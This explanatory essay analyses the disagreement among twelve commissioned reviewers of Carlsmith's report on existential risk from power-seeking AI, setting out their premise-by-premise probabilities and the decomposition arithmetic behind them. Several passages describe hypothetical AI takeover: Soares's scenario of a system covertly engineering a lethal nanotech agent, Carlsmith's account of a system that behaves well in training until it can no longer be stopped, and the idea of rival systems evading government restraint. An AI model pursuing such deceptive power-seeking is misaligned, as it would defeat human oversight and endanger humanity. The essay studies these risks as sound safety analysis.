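# What disagreement among commissioned reviewers reveals about a risk argument

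## What is a commissioned review of a risk report?

A commissioned review is a written assessment of a report that the report's author, funder or publisher requests and usually pays for. Organisations that study catastrophic risks rely on such reviews because many of their long reports never go through an academic journal. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation in the United States, sought reviews of a report by its own analyst Joe Carlsmith. In the report, Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 5% that AI systems which seek power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the future open to civilisation. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2021) lists the reviewers' final answers, which ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a nearly four-million-fold difference. The reviewers had all read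 the same report and most had filled in the same form, so the gap raises the questions of whether their numbers measure anything and what Carlsmith should have done with them.

### Who picks the reviewers, and what they can stop

In journal peer review, an editor chooses the referees, and their advice influences whether the paper is published. The author often never learns their names, and they are rarely paid. Bouchard (2026), in *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts*, urged organisations in effective altruism (EA), a movement that publishes many reports on catastrophic risk, to pay for outside criticism of this kind. In the comments, Clara Torres Latorre, a mathematician, explained that journal referees work in hours their university salaries already cover, and expect others to referee their papers in turn. Her last review took 10 to 15 hours. Journals usually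 allow 60 to 90 days for a review, and the whole process takes at least six months and sometimes years.

Open Philanthropy approached the reviewers of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* and also employed its author, Carlsmith, who stressed in the report that the views were personal and not the institution's. However harsh their reviews, the reviewers could not block publication. John Halstead's book-length *Climate Change & Longtermism* went through a similar process. Halstead paid the reviewers from outside effective altruism so that they would read in depth, and kept the decision to publish. One of the scientists involved later told readers that he could vouch as an expert only for certain parts of the physical climate science. Experts may therefore vouch for only a few parts of a report described as "reviewed by experts", or for much more of it.

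Nobody has to act on a commissioned review. The philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest of the estimates for Carlsmith's report, commented on Bouchard's post that Open Philanthropy used to commission quite a few academic reviews, that some were unenthusiastic, and that action did not always follow. Bouchard replied that commissioning reviews and then ignoring them is pointless. That goes too far, because a critical review can still help readers who see it, even if the report's author ignores it.

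The other large difference is that a commissioned review may be published, while most referee reports stay in an editor's files. Open Philanthropy asked each reviewer for permission to publish their answers and, separately, to attach their name. Carlsmith's list now has twelve reviewers, two of them anonymous (a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist). An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format.

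A journal would probably not have published the reviewers' widely differing probabilities. Thorstad leaves personal probabilities out of academic papers, on the grounds that a paper's arguments seldom support a particular number and that referees would demand its removal. Some disagreements are not published at all. An editor at a philosophy of science journal rejected Thorstad's paper on theorems about power-seeking, partly out of worry that publishing a criticism could lend legitimacy to the arguments it criticized. The disagreement among Carlsmith's reviewers is visible because a funder asked for their probabilities and put them online. Academic philosophers may disagree just as widely, but there is no similar table of their probabilities.

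Some arrangements fall between the two. The Unjournal publishes evaluations, ratings and author responses for research it does not publish itself. Under its *Conventional guidelines for referee reports*, evaluators rate a paper numerically and discuss its main claims and methods, but do not say whether to accept or reject it. AI companies have also begun to commission outside reviews of their risk reports.

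### Open Philanthropy's reviewer form

Each reviewer received Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a document with instructions to read the report, type in answers and email the file back. The answers went to Carlsmith by default, to help with the next version, but reviewers could privately send any remarks they didn't want Carlsmith to see. Carlsmith was also available by email or for a call while they read.

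The opening questions are ones that any journal referee would recognise: whether the project makes sense, what the key argument is, whether the report is clear and convincing. After that the form follows the argument premise by premise, a premise being one of the steps that must all hold for the conclusion to follow. Carlsmith's argument has six, all dated to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks which confer power (scientific research, say, or military strategy), that make plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for them.
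2. There are strong incentives to build such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that will not seek power against their designers' intentions than to build ones that will, but that look attractive enough to use anyway.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, with damage of, say, more than $1 trillion.
5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
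6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Reviewers commented on Carlsmith's reasoning at each stage and gave a rough probability for each premise, assuming all the earlier ones were true. Near the end of the form, they were shown Carlsmith's own six probabilities, asked whether any looked unreasonable, and then asked for their own overall estimate.

Open Philanthropy wanted numbers, however rough, rather than phrases like "plausible" or "significant risk". A footnote explains the numbers in terms of bets. Someone who thinks an event is less than 10% likely would rather bet $10,000 on a ten-sided die coming up 1 than on the event. This comparison works well for 10%, but 0.00002% would require a die with five million sides, and people have little intuition for odds that small.

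The reviewers saw Carlsmith's numbers before settling on their own. One reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, whose earlier work on AI risk arguments had helped to inspire the report, had already read drafts and discussed the matter with Carlsmith. The twelve answers are therefore not independent. If anything, though, seeing Carlsmith's 5% should have drawn the reviewers towards it, which makes the differences between their estimates more striking.

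Carlsmith then wrote replies into the reviews, under the initials "JC". In Aschenbrenner's review (*Alignment report reviewer questions*, 2021), the replies are often longer than the remarks they answer. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected a dangerous AI system to face many rivals, which would restrain it much as competition and society's other checks restrain Amazon or China. Carlsmith replied that humans could lose out even if no single system wins. Humans compete with one another, yet chimpanzees have still lost out to humans as a whole, and people could lose out in the same way to many competing AI systems. This left the narrower question of whether humans, with the tools they can control, would stay competitive in such a world, which Carlsmith thought was the source of much of the disagreement.

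A crux is a question whose answer would considerably change someone's estimate. Knowing a reviewer's cruxes is much more useful to a report's author than a percentage alone. Aschenbrenner volunteered two: how likely it is that many AI systems would deceive people in a correlated way over a long period, and how likely a sudden leap in one system's abilities ("foom") is. Aschenbrenner wrote that technical work on either could substantially change the estimate.

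### Conclusion, argument and wording

A reviewer whose estimate differs from the author's may reject the conclusion, think the argument for it is weak, or have understood the question differently. People often confuse these cases, but each calls for a different response.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares called the report clear, extensive and well-reasoned. He agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure was "much too low". A journal referee with that opinion might well recommend publication, since a report can be well reasoned even if another careful person would choose different inputs.

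Garfinkel mainly objected to Carlsmith's argument from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals all give a capable planner reason to seek power, since power helps with nearly everything. In Carlsmith's version, if a system of the relevant kind misbehaves at all because its objectives are flawed, it will very probably also seek power in some situations. Garfinkel gave a counterexample on the Open Philanthropy form. Trainers want a machine to avoid both violence and doors marked "FIRE EXIT". They punish anything that even resembles violence, and the machine learns to avoid it. But the training building has only one fire exit, so the machine learns to avoid only that particular door. In a new building, it goes through fire exits but still harms nobody. It misbehaves without seeking power, and Garfinkel saw no reason to think such cases are rare. Carlsmith conceded that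 the area needed more clarity.

An objection like this doesn't settle the conclusion, because someone could accept the fire-exit case in full and still expect catastrophe for another reason. Garfinkel put the probability of catastrophe at 0.4%, but his estimate also depended on judgements about how easily training could instil an aversion to seizing power.

Wording also caused trouble, as when Garfinkel was unsure what counts as "permanently disempowering" humanity. Garfinkel considered whether the phrase applies to the world of the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which software copies of human minds take over the economy, and could see a case for both yes and no. Carlsmith replied that the answer depends on whether the copies are human and how intentional the handover was, and allowed that a takeover through voluntary trade was something of an edge case. Two reviewers with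 identical expectations about the future could give quite different answers to the premise about disempowerment because they classify such futures differently.

It can take a long exchange to find out whether a disagreement is about substance or the meaning of a word. On the review form, Garfinkel doubted that a common type of neural network, with its weights frozen, could plan at all. Carlsmith suspected that Garfinkel used "planning" to mean a process by which a system improves its way of acting through simulated experience, while he himself meant any decision based on predictions of the action's effects. They were still discussing this in the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, where Carlsmith resorted to the labels "Joe-planning" and "Ben-planning". A good part of the dispute was about the word, but perhaps not all of it, since Garfinkel also suspected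 that differences over planning were an underrated source of disagreement about the risk itself.

### The arithmetic

To illustrate the mathematics, suppose an engineer writes a report on an old dam above a town, arguing that a dam failure will kill people there within twenty years. The argument has three premises: a flood rises to the top of the dam, the dam then breaks, and the water reaches the town before everyone has left. Two reviewers, Rosa and Karl, each assign a probability to every premise.

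| Premise | Rosa | Karl | Rosa's figure divided by Karl's | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood reaches the top | 80% | 40% | 2 | 0.3 |
| The dam breaks, given the flood | 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 2.0 |
| The water arrives before everyone has left, given the break | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.7 |
| All three | 20% | 0.02% | 1,000 | 3.0 |

The second and third rows hold *conditional probabilities*: the probability of a premise given that all the earlier premises are true. Multiplying down a column gives the probability that everything happens:

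P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

In Rosa's case, the flood comes in 80 out of 100 imagined twenty-year periods, the dam breaks in 40 of those 80, and the water catches people in 20 of those 40. Splitting a risk into premises and multiplying their probabilities in this way is called a *decomposition*.

Estimating a probability "given" some condition is hard for a reviewer. Karl has to picture a flood that he thinks will probably never come, and then judge the dam in that world, where the flood may also have washed out the road that people would leave by. If he forgets the condition and writes down the chance that a flood comes and breaks the dam (0.2%, the product of his first two figures), he counts the chance of a flood twice, and his final answer drops from 0.02% to 0.008%. Even without this mistake, the product can surprise a reviewer. Garfinkel wrote in the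 same comment thread that he would have predicted an answer closer to a couple of percent than to the 0.4% that his own six numbers implied.

An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten. The base-10 logarithm of a ratio is the number of orders of magnitude it contains, so a factor of 1,000 is 3 and a factor of 2 is about 0.3. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the gaps in the last column add up to the total gap, 0.3 + 2.0 + 0.7 = 3.0. The strength of the dam therefore accounts for two thirds of the gap between Rosa and Karl, and that fraction is its *share of the spread*. Percentage points would be misleading here because Rosa and Karl differ by 40 points on both the flood and the evacuation, yet the evacuation contributes more than twice as much to their final disagreement. Going from 50% to 10% divides the answer by five, while going from 80% to 40% only halves it.

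*Odds* are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Rosa's 20% is odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. Odds and probability are almost equal when the probability is very small, but they differ greatly near certainty. Moving from 90% to 99% barely changes the logarithm of the probability, but it raises the odds from 9 to 99 and cuts the town's chance of escape from 10% to 1%.

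The choice of measure affects how lopsided the estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers look. A reviewer's probability could be at most twenty times 5%, because that is 100%, but it could be smaller than 5% by any factor, whereas odds have no upper limit. The distance from 0.00002% to 77% is about 6.6 orders of magnitude in probability and about 7.2 in odds.

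## What did the reviewers of Carlsmith's AI risk report say?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) put a probability on each of the six premises, hoping to make debate more productive. He calls the AI systems in the first premise *APS systems*, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

| Premise | In plain words | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
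| Timelines | By 2070, people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look good enough to use | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures | Some seek power against their designers' intentions and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
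| Disempowerment | Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises. He was unsure of his numbers. In a footnote, he put his low estimate at about 0.1% and his high one at about 40%, and eight of the twelve reviewers gave estimates within that range.

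Carlsmith uses "incentives" in a broad sense. If a factory can only make flammable tables, it has an incentive to make them, even though its customers would prefer fireproof ones. Companies could likewise have strong incentives to build APS systems merely because those are the cheapest way to get useful AI.

The alignment premise reflects a worry that training rewards behaviour and may leave a system with objectives nobody chose. Trainers may reward a stand-in for what they want, as when human judges rewarded an AI system that only appeared to grasp an object. A system may also do well in training while aiming at something other than what was rewarded. Evolution, for example, selected humans for passing on their genes, but few men are eager to donate sperm, even though doing so could pass on their genes.

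Carlsmith still went no higher than 40%. He explained in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing should expose many problems before anyone uses a system. He also expected "warning shots", smaller accidents that alert people to the danger, which is partly why he gave high-impact failures a probability of only 65%. Damage of $1 trillion, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is also far less severe than humanity losing control of its future.

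### The twelve sets of numbers

According to *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Open Philanthropy approached a few of the reviewers because it expected them to have well-developed views that differed from Carlsmith's in one direction or the other. Others responded to a note sent to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford, or were found in other ways. Open Philanthropy did not prioritize finding out what mainstream machine-learning researchers thought. The table below is therefore not a representative sample of expert opinion, and some of the range in views comes from how Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers.

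| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | not given | 95%* | 95% for the last three together* | | | over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
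| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith, for comparison* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | not given | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
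| Anonymous 2 | over 99%* | 50% | not given | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1%* | below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The asterisks mark entries that don't fit the columns. Soares used a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, with three premises and no premise about incentives. Anonymous 2 may have meant "over 0.99%" for timelines, and may have misread the premise about catastrophe. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but he distrusted the multiplication and answered 65%. Lifland's 30% rises to 35–40% if it includes every existential catastrophe that AI helps cause.

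Some reviewers nearer the middle had complaints that are not reflected in their percentages. Lifland thought the premises missed some routes to disaster, such as people using a dangerous system that never looked attractive. Nanda thought Carlsmith described decisions to use AI systems too much as a rational weighing of pros and cons and said too little about human biases. Levinstein wanted more on the possibility that people hand over power voluntarily. Tarsney suspected that in some futures where AI systems take power, humans ought to have given it to them anyway.

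### Why Soares and Kokotajlo expected catastrophe

Soares thinks about AI risk largely in terms of a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder can overpower everyone else. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argued that an AI system would mostly need better thinking to gain such a lead. Living cells already contain ribosomes, which build proteins to order. A system that understood proteins well enough could design microscopic machines, pay people over the internet to do the laboratory work, and release something that spreads undetected into every human bloodstream before it kills. Soares also expected ability to rise in jumps. He wrote that he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours by six-year-olds. If ability does rise in jumps, AI systems would spend little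 time strong enough to cause a frightening accident but too weak to overpower everyone, so people shouldn't count on such accidents to warn them.

Carlsmith found the example of the six-year-olds more convincing than the nanotechnology example. The first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and later ones gradually became able to cross the Atlantic. He could imagine nanotechnology improving in the same way. Soares replied that getting 90% of the way to a design might allow many impressive things, but it wouldn't save 90% of the world.

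They also disagreed about whether an AI system could do such advanced engineering without the kind of planning that leads to power-seeking. A squirrel hides nuts for the winter without working out what else might help it survive, and Carlsmith wondered whether an AI system could design nanotechnology in a similarly narrow way. Soares doubted it. He argued that a model trained to predict the position of every atom in an enzyme would put nearly all its effort into atoms in the middle, while the enzyme's usefulness depends on a few atoms at its binding site. Finding a design that works requires concentrating on the details that matter for the result, which Soares already counts as planning towards a goal.

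The enzyme example gives Soares's argument less support than it needs, though, because a system could track which atoms matter to a reaction without tracking who might switch it off. Soares did agree that if a narrow method existed, it would be the best known way to save the world. His numbers leave a 23% chance of survival, and 15 of those percentage points come from the chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070.

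Kokotajlo, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, offered a quick check on Carlsmith's 5% in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*:

P(catastrophe by 2070) ≥ P(APS systems by 2035) × P(catastrophe given APS systems by 2035)

Kokotajlo assumed that Carlsmith would grant at least a 10% chance of APS systems by 2035, and thought that catastrophe would then be about 50% likely. Multiplying these gives a 5% chance of catastrophe, before counting any risk from 2035 to 2070. With Kokotajlo's own estimate of 60% for APS systems by 2035, the result is 30%.

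The inequality is sound, so Carlsmith disputed the 50%. Kokotajlo had argued that if APS systems came early, there would be few or no warning shots, too little time for safety research, and governments no more competent than they had been during COVID. Carlsmith expected warning shots even in that case. He also did not see why being able to build some APS systems should mean that far stronger ones would follow quickly.

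Kokotajlo also thought Carlsmith's probabilities for alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment were too low. They multiply to about 10%, so Carlsmith was about 90% confident that humanity would keep its power even if APS systems were possible and there were strong incentives to build them. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the same premises multiply to 64%. He thought Carlsmith's reasons for optimism, mainly that people see dangers coming and pull back, would also have led people to underestimate the chance of a nuclear winter in the twentieth century. Carlsmith replied that nuclear weapons, unlike most AI systems, are built to destroy things, and that even a nuclear winter would probably leave some of humanity in charge of its future. The comparison is limited evidence for either side, because we can only guess how likely a nuclear winter was.

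In a later exchange under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Kokotajlo and Carlsmith found that they both expected OpenAI's GPT language models to keep improving as they grew. They disagreed about whether better text prediction would lead to APS systems. Kokotajlo gave that a 50% chance by 2030, and Carlsmith gave it 20%. Kokotajlo thought this difference hardly mattered for decisions, while Carlsmith thought it might matter a good deal.

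### Why Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner thought it unlikely

Garfinkel named alignment difficulty as the most important disagreement and gave it 15%. Besides the fire-exit case, he described on the Open Philanthropy form a toy car that can start its engine or leave it off. The car can move in a huge number of ways with the engine running but can only sit still with it off, so starting the engine is the best first move for almost any goal. Yet a trainer who wants the engine off only has to penalise the car whenever it starts the engine. Giving the car many more speeds would make starting the engine far more powerful, but no harder to train away. The fact that power helps with most goals is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to train a system not to seize it.

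A real AI system has many more dangerous options than a toy car, and trainers can't penalise every one of them. Garfinkel allowed for this, but thought a system that had been constantly punished for violence would have to generalise extraordinarily badly to conquer the world. Between a helpful personal assistant and a system competent enough to do that, he expected many intermediate systems that manipulate people or make clumsy grabs for power, which trainers would notice. Human evolution didn't worry him much either. By high-end estimates, people who passed on their genes may have committed an average of about 0.25 murders each. Many people still treat violence as close to off-limits even though evolution often rewarded it, and AI developers would almost never reward it.

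Carlsmith worried less about trainers rewarding bad behaviour than about them rewarding good behaviour that came from bad motives. A system being trained to do science might come to want to learn as much science as possible. If it also understood its situation, it might work out that it should behave well until nobody could stop it. Trainers would then see none of Garfinkel's clumsy intermediate stages, and each reward for good behaviour would strengthen the scheming. This is a good answer to the claim that trainers would notice, but it assumes that the system acquires an ambitious goal and hides it successfully. Carlsmith conceded that this was a "pretty specific kind of story" and that he should be clear about how much of the argument depends on it.

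Garfinkel also gave the example of a couch potato who mostly stays at home playing video games. This person makes plans and understands what power is, but doesn't try to grab it. Carlsmith pointed out that a couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. People who seem unambitious may only lack easy opportunities, and a system much better than humans at science and strategy would have plenty of them. Garfinkel did not know whether dangerous AI is more like a plane crash, which happens unless engineers work hard to prevent it, or like exploding trousers, which no sensible way of making trousers would produce.

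Aschenbrenner reached almost the same total as Garfinkel while accepting Carlsmith's numbers for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. He had doubts about timelines and about what happens after things start to go wrong. With Carlsmith's timelines, Aschenbrenner's total would have been about 1.3%.

Aschenbrenner expected governments, as well as rival AI systems, to restrain a dangerous AI. On the Open Philanthropy form, he suggested that the US Navy could stop shipments of computer chips to a rogue system and that missiles could destroy its data centres. He thought governments would be willing to act because societies are, if anything, too cautious about new technology. As evidence he cited the pandemic, when authorities halted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over tiny side effects and no country in 2020 tried deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines faster. Kokotajlo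 had cited the same pandemic as a reason for pessimism. The two readings are compatible, since a government can be very cautious and still respond badly to a danger it faces.

Carlsmith's counterexample to this caution was gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He also argued that cutting off chips might come too late, because a finished system could do serious harm with much less computing power than it took to train. Aschenbrenner found it implausible that American and Chinese military systems would all fail in the same way and work together against humans. Carlsmith replied that they wouldn't need to work together, because if nobody had found out how to build safe APS systems, every country's systems would be unsafe for the same reason.

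Aschenbrenner also doubted that a takeover would be a catastrophe, partly because he thought people would fight an obviously hostile AI system and probably win. The systems that did take over would then mostly be ones whose goals were only slightly off. He gave the example of a system that maximises GDP and neglects opera, and compared its takeover to an election victory for a party one dislikes. His argument works only if people could have stopped the takeover had they cared enough, and Carlsmith expected that in most such cases they would care a great deal and still fail. Carlsmith also doubted that GDP would remain a good measure of human welfare once a very capable system pushed it as high as possible.

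Aschenbrenner linked his 50% estimate for catastrophe to a different idea, that AI systems might have better values than people. He argued that evolution, though crude, gave humans a sophisticated morality, and he saw no reason to assume that AI training would do worse. Carlsmith did not expect a system trained to maximise clicks on a website to end up with anything like human morality.

### Thorstad's 0.00002%

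Thorstad gave a 75% probability that APS systems would become possible, which is higher than Carlsmith's estimate. His total is very low mainly because he gave 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both, his total would have been 0.7%, close to Garfinkel's and Aschenbrenner's.

In his review, Thorstad asked for a positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that humanity would lose power permanently. He has since developed the first objection in academic papers. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, challenged mathematical results that are meant to make the idea precise. One such result, which the AI researcher Alex Turner had described to Carlsmith in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, is that in a simple model of decision-making, the best strategy for most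 possible rewards is to keep many options open. Garfinkel's toy car example suggests why such a theorem might not settle the matter, since developers don't pick rewards at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argued that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the thesis's leading defences establishes such a version.

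Carlsmith later acknowledged that instrumental convergence was one of the weakest parts of his report. His version of the idea covered only what a system would do in some possible situations, but the danger depends on the situations it actually meets. Assessing that danger requires judging how well people can control the system's combined objectives, abilities and circumstances. For systems that could not take over easily, Carlsmith thought he had a list of reasons for concern but no very clean argument.

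This concession supports Thorstad's criticism more than his estimate of 0.1%. Someone who finds the argument for a premise weak should return to the probability they would have given it without the argument. They would reach 0.1% only if they already thought the premise very unlikely, and a gap in Carlsmith's reasoning doesn't show that it is.

### Two per cent for different reasons

Wallace, a philosopher of physics, and Anonymous 1, the software engineer, both reached a final estimate of 2% but disagreed about nearly every step behind it. Wallace gave APS systems a 10% chance of being possible by 2070, compared with Anonymous 1's 90%. Wallace suspected that learning how to build an APS system would be closely tied to understanding its goals, and he doubted that developers would instil goals with anything as crude as training data. But if such systems did arrive and were hard to align, he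 thought trillion-dollar failures were 95% likely. Anonymous 1 put that likelihood at only 10%, trusting that warning shots and feedback would let people fix problems in time.

The reviewers' numbers imply that they would revise their overall estimates by very different amounts if the early premises turned out to be true. The next table shows what four of these estimates would become, assuming the reviewers didn't change their numbers for the later premises. Wallace gave no figure for the last premise, so his row treats disempowerment as certain to be a catastrophe.

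| Reviewer | Original estimate | If APS systems become possible | If the first four premises come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 2% | 17% | 75% |
| Anonymous 1 | 2% | 2.5% | 63% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 2.1% | 10% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.4% | 23% |

If APS systems arrived, Wallace would be alarmed, but Anonymous 1 would hardly worry and would become alarmed only after a trillion-dollar failure. After such a failure, Garfinkel would be more than twice as worried as Aschenbrenner, because Garfinkel had counted on training to prevent these failures, while Aschenbrenner counted on people to contain them.

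## Which premises divided the reviewers most?

Nine of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers gave a probability for all six premises. The products of those probabilities range from 44% (Kokotajlo) to 0.00002% (Thorstad), a ratio of about two million to one. Alignment difficulty accounts for 48% of that spread and disempowerment for 36%. Most of this result comes from Thorstad's answers, though. Without them, the two premises account for 25% each. In a second set of reviews, by people with strong forecasting records, disempowerment again stands out as a source of disagreement, but alignment difficulty contributes very little.

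### Dividing the spread among six premises

The dam report had only two reviewers, so a premise's share of the disagreement was how much of the gap between them it explained. Nine reviewers form 36 pairs, so the calculation uses each reviewer's distance from the group average instead.

The first step is to take the base-10 logarithm of each answer and drop the minus sign. This gives the number of orders of magnitude by which the answer lowers the reviewer's final estimate. Each row of the table adds up to the reviewer's total, apart from rounding.

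| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Lifland | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Levinstein | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Nanda | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 1.05 |
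| Tarsney | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.45 |
| Anonymous 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.64 |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.28 |
| Garfinkel | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 2.39 |
| Thorstad | 0.12 | 0.70 | 3.00 | 0.52 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 6.66 |
| *Average* | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 1.92 |

The second step compares each column with the totals. The *variance* of the totals is the average squared distance between a reviewer's total and the average total of 1.92. The *covariance* of a premise with the totals multiplies two distances for each reviewer, one from the premise's average and one from the average total, and then averages the products. It is large when the reviewers with the lowest final estimates are also the ones who gave that premise a low probability. Then:

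share of the spread = covariance of the premise with the total ÷ variance of the total

For alignment difficulty, Thorstad is 2.42 above the premise's average and 4.73 above the average total, and the product of these distances is 11.5. Kokotajlo is below both averages, by 0.45 and 1.56, so the product is also positive, at 0.7. The products for all nine reviewers add up to 13.9, and the squared distances of their totals from the average total add up to 29.2. Alignment difficulty's share is 13.9 divided by 29.2, or 48%. The six premises' shares always add up to 100% because the six columns add up to the total.

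| Premise | All nine reviewers | Without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 48% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 36% | 25% |
| Incentives | 9% | 2% |
| High-impact failures | 6% | 17% |
| Timelines | 1% | 20% |
| Catastrophe | under 1% | 11% |

A premise can have a small share even if reviewers disagreed about it. Their answers on timelines ran from 25% to 90%, and the two reviewers with the lowest answers, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel, also had low final estimates. But Thorstad gave timelines 75% and still had the lowest final estimate, which removes most of the correlation. Excluding Thorstad, reviewers disagreed most about high-impact failures, mainly because Anonymous 1 gave that premise 10%. But Anonymous 1 was so confident about most of the other premises that their final estimate was still near the middle of the group, so the 10% explains little of the difference between high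 and low final estimates.

### How one reviewer changes the ranking

Thorstad's review alone accounts for 77% of the variance. Without it, the remaining eight products differ by a factor of about 100, and no premise dominates. The share for timelines rises from almost nothing to 20%, while incentives drop from third place to last. The shares therefore describe these nine people and are weak evidence about AI researchers or philosophers in general. If another reviewer had given one extreme answer, a different premise could have ranked first. Including the three reviewers missing from the calculation might also have changed the shares, since Anonymous 2 put the probability of disempowerment far below 1% and Wallace put the probability for timelines at only 10%.

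Alignment difficulty ranks first partly because the spread is measured on a logarithmic scale, which magnifies disagreements near zero. Going from 1% to 0.1% counts as much as going from 100% to 10%, though few people could say whether 1% or 0.1% better matched their opinion. If Thorstad had answered 1% for alignment difficulty instead of 0.1%, his final estimate would still have been below one in 400,000, but disempowerment would have ranked first, with 43% of the spread compared with 37% for alignment difficulty.

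As in the dam example, disagreements between probabilities near 100% add little to the gap between reviewers' overall estimates. Kokotajlo puts the probability of disempowerment at 95% and Lifland puts it at 80%. Kokotajlo's chance of avoiding it is therefore a quarter of Lifland's (5% against 20%), but the difference adds only 0.07 orders of magnitude to the gap between theirs.

Logarithms are still the right way to explain why reviewers who each multiplied six numbers got such different results, but they are a poor guide to which disagreements matter most for a decision. If spending on a risk should rise in proportion to its probability, the gap between Kokotajlo's 44% and Levinstein's 11% matters about 80 times as much as the gap between Garfinkel's 0.4% and Thorstad's near-zero, even though the second gap is a factor of 18,000.

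The eight reviewers other than Thorstad also each tended to be pessimistic or optimistic across several premises. The variance of their totals is about twice the sum of the variances of the six premises. The two would be roughly equal if reviewers' answers to different premises were uncorrelated. So about half of the variance in the totals comes from reviewers being generally pessimistic or optimistic. One explanation is that several premises depend on the same question, such as how well people respond to danger. Another is that Open Philanthropy approached some reviewers because it expected them to disagree with Carlsmith overall, which would bring in people who lean one way throughout.

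### Thorstad's doubts about extreme power-seeking

Much of the spread comes from Thorstad's answers on alignment difficulty and disempowerment. His paper on instrumental convergence helps explain his doubts by separating three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that capable agents will therefore tend to pursue power. The strongest, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses its own power.

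Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the idea unappealing.

Misalignment also comes in degrees. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about people losing power, or value something else so highly that it outweighed that loss. Thorstad doesn't think the known failures of AI training come close to this. In one, an agent meant to water tomatoes was rewarded for seeing few dry ones, so it put a bucket over its head. That system was very simple, and he expects systems trained on most of human knowledge to understand instructions better.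 He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

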